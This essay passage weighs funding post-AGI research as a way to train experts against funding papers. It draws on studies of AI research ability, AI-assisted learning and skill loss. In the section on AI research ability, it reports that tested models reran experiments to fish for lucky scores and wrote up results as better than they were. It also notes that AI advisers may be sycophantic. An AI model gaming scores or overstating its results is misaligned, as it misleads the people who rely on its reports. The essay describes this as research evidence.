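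General skills also give a funder little reason to choose post-AGI research, since research in economics, law or statistics would probably teach the same skills with better feedback and prepare people for more employers. As in the comparison with alignment research, the case for funding post-AGI research as training depends on a need for specialists in digital minds or space. The evidence from radio astronomy does not show whether that need exists, because the employers who hired astronomers did not need them to know about galaxies.

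The two benefits can conflict. An astronomer who leaves to design aircraft shows that general skills transfer, but is no longer available as an astronomer. If most people trained in post-AGI research leave for ordinary jobs, society may gain from their skills but lack experts to consult when it has to make decisions about digital minds.

The reply works best for people who go on to work where those decisions will be made. A space-governance researcher who joins a foreign ministry and spends ten years on fishing and trade treaties would get regular feedback, earn colleagues' trust and remember enough about space to be useful when negotiations begin. That career would meet most of the conditions that made trained scientists valuable to companies. Some former GovAI fellows have gone into government, but there seem to be no studies of how often people with this kind of training later influence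 the decisions it was meant to prepare them for.

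## Is it still worth training people when AI does much of the research?

Training someone for ten years to advise on a space treaty makes sense only if governments still want human advisers at the end, and AI may be able to do the job by then. But a minister who gets long reports from an AI may need someone who can tell which parts to believe, which would make experts more valuable. AI could also change the value of papers, because it can read everything on a subject far faster than any official.

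### What AI can do in research in late 2026

AI does best at research where someone can check the answer. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration on AI that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They criticized AI companies but accepted that AI models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics a week earlier, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*.

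AI does worse when it has to decide what would count as an answer, or when to give up on an idea. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models and separate money for computing. They did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

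The agents started with sensible ideas, close to those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers pointed out the weaknesses, the agents added caveats and carried on. They also stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them, but the scores were not close to acceptance.

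Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked a narrower question and also got a weak result. They told two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, in Fable 5's words "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups also made the results look better than they were.

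A newer test supports the same conclusion. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell below the target on 25 machine-learning problems in which they had to design their own experiments and measures of success.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the study of the two papers, so their essay is not separate evidence, but Owen and Bye's is. Most post-AGI research is open-ended, since no computer can check whether a rule for sharing asteroids is fair. That may protect human experts for a while. But Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

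### Will the training pay off in time?

A student who begins a doctorate in autumn 2027 will probably finish in 2032 or 2033. Many people who build AI expect it to be a capable researcher before then. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI, gives a roughly 30 per cent chance that Google DeepMind will report by late 2027 that a model has crossed one of its thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research. *Which questions can't we punt?* predicts that strategic research will grow a hundredfold in about the time a short doctorate takes.

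Past progress gives some support to the early dates. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates the length of task that AI can complete about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. According to Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, this was about 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in 2026. If that growth continued, it would take a little under four years to reach 10,000 hours, roughly the working time in a five-year doctorate. This does not predict when AI will be able to earn a doctorate, because METR's measure allows AI to fail half the time and a doctorate is not one long task with a clear finish.

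A simple calculation shows how much the risk of replacement matters. Suppose an expert works for 30 years after training, and in every year, including the years of training, there is the same chance *h* that AI makes this kind of expert permanently unnecessary. Then:

Expected useful years = Σ (1 − *h*)^*t*

The sum covers the 30 working years, and *t* is the number of years since training began.

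| Chance of replacement each year | Useful years after a five-year doctorate | Useful years after one year of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 30 |
| 5% | 11.5 | 14.2 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 7.8 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 3.2 |

Even a 5 per cent chance removes more than half of the doctorate's useful years. The risk reduces the value of long training more than that of short training, so it favours teaching a lawyer or philosopher about digital minds over starting with someone who has just left university. But the short course would have to produce a comparable expert, and one year is probably enough only for people who already have most of the skills.

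The right value of *h* depends on institutions as well as on AI. Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. Their example is medicine, where AI may find new drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years. Similarly, a foreign ministry might keep human negotiators long after an AI could draft a better treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much faster change, but they also noted in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that British and American civil servants working in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful public AI models.

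AI may replace trainees sooner than it replaces experts. In July 2026 Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Supervisors take on junior people partly because they need the help. If AI provides that help more cheaply, fewer people will get the early experience that turns them into experts, unless a funder pays for it as training.

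### Who will judge the AI's advice?

If people go on making the decisions, they will need some way to judge AI output. A computer program can check every step of a mathematical proof, but a minister's staff would have no such test, or even a numerical score, for a report on the rights of digital minds. Owen and Bye's task did have a numerical score, and they still had to check every result themselves because the models' claims were misleading.

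MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that an AI adviser might be sycophantic, tending to confirm what the user already believes. They point out that officials already choose human advisers partly for loyalty and shared ideology, so some may prefer an AI that agrees with them. An independent expert could notice if the AI left out the main objection to a minister's plan.

The value of such an expert depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations and 70 are good. An expert who stops half of the bad ones and mistakenly rejects 5 per cent of the good ones will stop 15 bad recommendations and lose three or four good ones. If a later AI is right 95 times out of 100, the same expert will stop two or three bad recommendations and lose almost five good ones. The minister would then do better to follow the AI without asking the expert, unless accepting a bad recommendation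 does much more harm than rejecting a good one. If accepting a bad treaty does ten times as much harm as missing a good one, for example, the expert is still well worth having.

Human judgement should therefore keep its value longest in decisions that are high-stakes and hard to reverse. Post-AGI researchers study many such decisions, but it is less certain that they would be good judges, since they get little feedback on their own work.

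The study by Kirgis and colleagues offers evidence on both sides of this question. The people who graded the agents' papers had spent months on exactly the same questions, so they could judge in detail whether the agents had made progress. This suggests that doing research on a subject prepares people to judge AI's work on it. But AI reviewers had already found many of the same faults, and the agents' self-review never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision. AI was already fairly good at recognizing bad research, but much worse at knowing what to do next.

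Judging research also takes fewer people than doing it. A ministry that once needed a large team to write a report on space law might need only two or three people who can assess an AI's report. A country could therefore want very good experts more than ever and still have little use for a big training programme.

### AI as a reader of research

Trained people have been more valuable than papers partly because organisations need expertise of their own, known as absorptive capacity, to use what others publish. If AI can read a paper, explain it and apply it to a specific problem, a ministry with no specialist could use research on digital minds, and one of the main reasons for valuing people above papers would be much weaker.

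AI could also speed up the slow creep of ideas into policy that Weiss described. When a question comes up, an official could ask an AI assistant that same day for everything relevant, including papers that nobody has opened since publication.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should prepare for this kind of use. Researchers could gather high-quality data about a subject so that developers can train AI to help with it sooner, and write well-scoped questions for AI to work on as soon as it is able. They argue that getting useful AI help even a few months earlier could matter a great deal, because it might then arrive before the problem it is needed for.

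For space governance, such data might be a record of past treaties on shared resources, listing what each required and whether countries obeyed. A well-scoped question might name the decision to be made, the options and the evidence that would favour each. Writing such questions seems to be useful work for people at present, because the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were poor at recognizing when they had answered a question adequately. But writing a good question takes an expert, so this kind of document makes experts' written work more valuable without making the experts unnecessary.

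Owen and Bye provide some evidence on how well AI can use a paper. After their main test, they tried newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, but it didn't match the original result. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and stopped after several failed experiments. The older Fable 5 also fell short when they gave it the text of the paper.

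The models had information about what others had done but could not get it to work, like the physicists who tried to build a laser from written sources. But one training method is limited evidence, and policy research may be easier to use from written sources alone. An official who reads about a voting rule for digital minds needs to understand and adapt an argument rather than run an experiment that is sensitive to small details.

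An AI that can apply today's papers well may soon be able to write better ones, so better AI readers will not necessarily make those papers more valuable. A paper that is mostly reasoning would then save an AI only the time needed to redo it. Records that AI cannot reconstruct by reasoning should stay useful for longer, such as interviews with the officials who negotiated an earlier treaty, or a survey of what people believed about digital minds before the law changed.

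### Does research done with AI still train the researcher?

Research has produced trained people along with papers because people had to do the work that led to the papers, and they learned by doing it. If AI does that work, a funder can get the paper without training anyone. A student might publish more than earlier students did but learn less. Researchers have studied this risk mostly in schools and in programming.

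*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version with safeguards to protect learning, and some without AI. PsyPost describes four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms.

| Group | Grades during practice, compared with no AI | Grades afterwards, without AI |
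|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 127% higher | Most of the harm gone |

Students had used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". Safeguards protected the students who had them, but their large gains during practice still did not lead to similar gains when they worked alone. Students who had used AI also overestimated how well they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Trainees who rely on AI may therefore not notice that they are learning too little.

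Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people closer to professional researchers. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the group who worked by hand averaged 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance.

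Quiz scores varied widely within the AI group. Twelve engineers who relied on the assistant to write or fix their code averaged less than 40 per cent. Another twelve, who asked it to explain ideas or its code, averaged 65 per cent or more. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn. They also took the quiz minutes after the task, and nobody knows what the two groups remembered a year later.

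The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title to mean that a novice never becomes good at something, as distinct from an expert getting worse through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the greater danger for a training programme. Today's experts can often see where an AI has gone wrong because they once did the same work, but their successors may not have done it.

AI can also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared hints from ChatGPT with hints from human tutors in an experiment with 274 people. Those who got ChatGPT's hints improved by 17 per cent, against 1.85 per cent for those with no help. These participants received worked solutions meant for learning, whereas the Turkish students could just ask for answers. The tool's design seems to matter more than whether AI is present.

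Researchers under pressure will not always choose the way of working that teaches them most. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with help available on request, then without it again. When help cost less, they asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. People who were struggling may have asked more, which would explain part of the difference. A doctoral student with a deadline and an excellent AI assistant has an even stronger reason to ask for help than someone solving puzzles in a study.

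Most of these experiments lasted hours or days, while a doctorate lasts years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies have repeatedly found that people's unaided ability stays the same or declines after AI help, but that nobody has measured the effect at scale. Some of the lost skills may not matter. If AI handles the programming, a student might complete ten projects in the time that three used to take, and get more practice at choosing questions and seeing which ideas fail. That could make AI-assisted research better training for judgement, provided the student still makes the choices, but none of the experiments tests this.

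The Fields Medal winners are worried about mathematics for similar reasons. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, they describe solving problems as both a tool for reaching understanding and a proxy for it, and they call students and ideas the profession's most precious resources. Teachers set problems largely so that students will develop the abilities research requires. Without people to develop AI's ideas further, mathematicians might stop passing knowledge from one generation to the next. In 정 (2026), *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, a Korean report, Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, says new graduate students need to struggle with exercises but are tempted to use an AI, which gives them one solution immediately, so they never look for others.

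In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Groups of people may likewise learn to interpret AI's proofs.

The declaration gives the views of eminent people with a stake in their profession, and it contains no measurements of learning. It also applies less directly to policy, because mathematicians value understanding for its own sake, while a government mainly wants a rule for asteroids that works. But if ministers still need people to judge AI's advice, those people must understand the subject, and they may not gain that understanding by supervising an AI that does all the thinking.

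A paper is also weaker evidence of its author's ability than it used to be. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site that does not prevent AI use, and linked them to entrant lists for two international contests that ban it. The patterns suggest that the contests' qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside their own practice and exclude those who use it instead of practising. Both groups can produce the same work when AI is available. To find out whether a research project has trained someone, a funder would likewise have to see what that person can do without AI.

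### A person and a paper compared

Some of the effects described so far strengthen the case for training people, and others weaken it. An example with invented numbers shows how they combine. Suppose a funder can pay for either one expert or one paper on a post-AGI problem, and that society gains the same amount whether decision-makers use the expert or the paper.

- *The person.* Each year there is a 0.9 chance that the expert stays in the field. When the decision comes, there is a 0.2 chance that officials consult this expert. The chance that human judgement still counts is 0.8 after three years and 0.4 after ten.
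- *The paper.* There is a 0.2 chance that it addresses the right question. If it does, there is a 0.3 chance that officials use it, or 0.8 if AI readers find it and apply it for them.

Multiplying the chances gives 0.9³ × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.12, for the person after three years, and 0.9¹⁰ × 0.2 × 0.4, or about 0.03, after ten. The paper's chance of use is 0.06 with human readers and 0.16 with AI readers, whenever the decision comes.

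| Decision comes in | Who reads the paper | Person | Paper | What would reverse the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | People | 0.12 | 0.06 | A chance of consultation below 10% |
| 3 years | AI | 0.12 | 0.16 | A chance of consultation above 27% |
| 10 years | People | 0.03 | 0.06 | A chance of consultation above 43% |
| 10 years | AI | 0.03 | 0.16 | A paper with less than a 3.5% chance of addressing the right question |

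In the last row, the person's chance would not be high enough even if officials were certain to consult them when human judgement still counted. It would rise only to 0.14, because most experts would have left the field or been replaced by AI.

The assumption of equal benefit probably favours the paper, because an expert can adapt to the details of a negotiation, while a paper may fit them badly. If a consultation did twice as much good as a paper, the expert would be ahead in both three-year cases and almost level with a paper that people read after ten years. To beat a paper with AI readers after ten years, a consultation would have to do nearly six times as much good.

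The example also accounts for AI unevenly. It reduces the person's value to reflect the chance that AI will make experts unnecessary, but doesn't reduce the paper's value to reflect the chance that AI will write a better one. If the same 0.4 applied to both after ten years, the paper's chance would fall to 0.024 with human readers, just below the person's 0.028. With AI readers it would still be 0.064, more than twice the person's.

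Even without AI, differences in cost could reverse the three-year result. If a paper costs half as much as training a person, the funder could buy two papers on separate questions. The chance that officials use at least one would be 1 − 0.94², which is also 0.12. If a paper costs a quarter as much, the funder could buy four, and the chance would rise to 0.22. However, a good research project can produce both an expert and a paper, so a funder does not always have to choose.

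The date matters most for someone who has not yet started training. If the chance that human judgement counts falls steadily from the third year to the tenth, then between six and seven years from now a trained person becomes worth less than a paper with human readers. Someone who starts a five-year doctorate today would be worth more than the paper for only a year or two after finishing.
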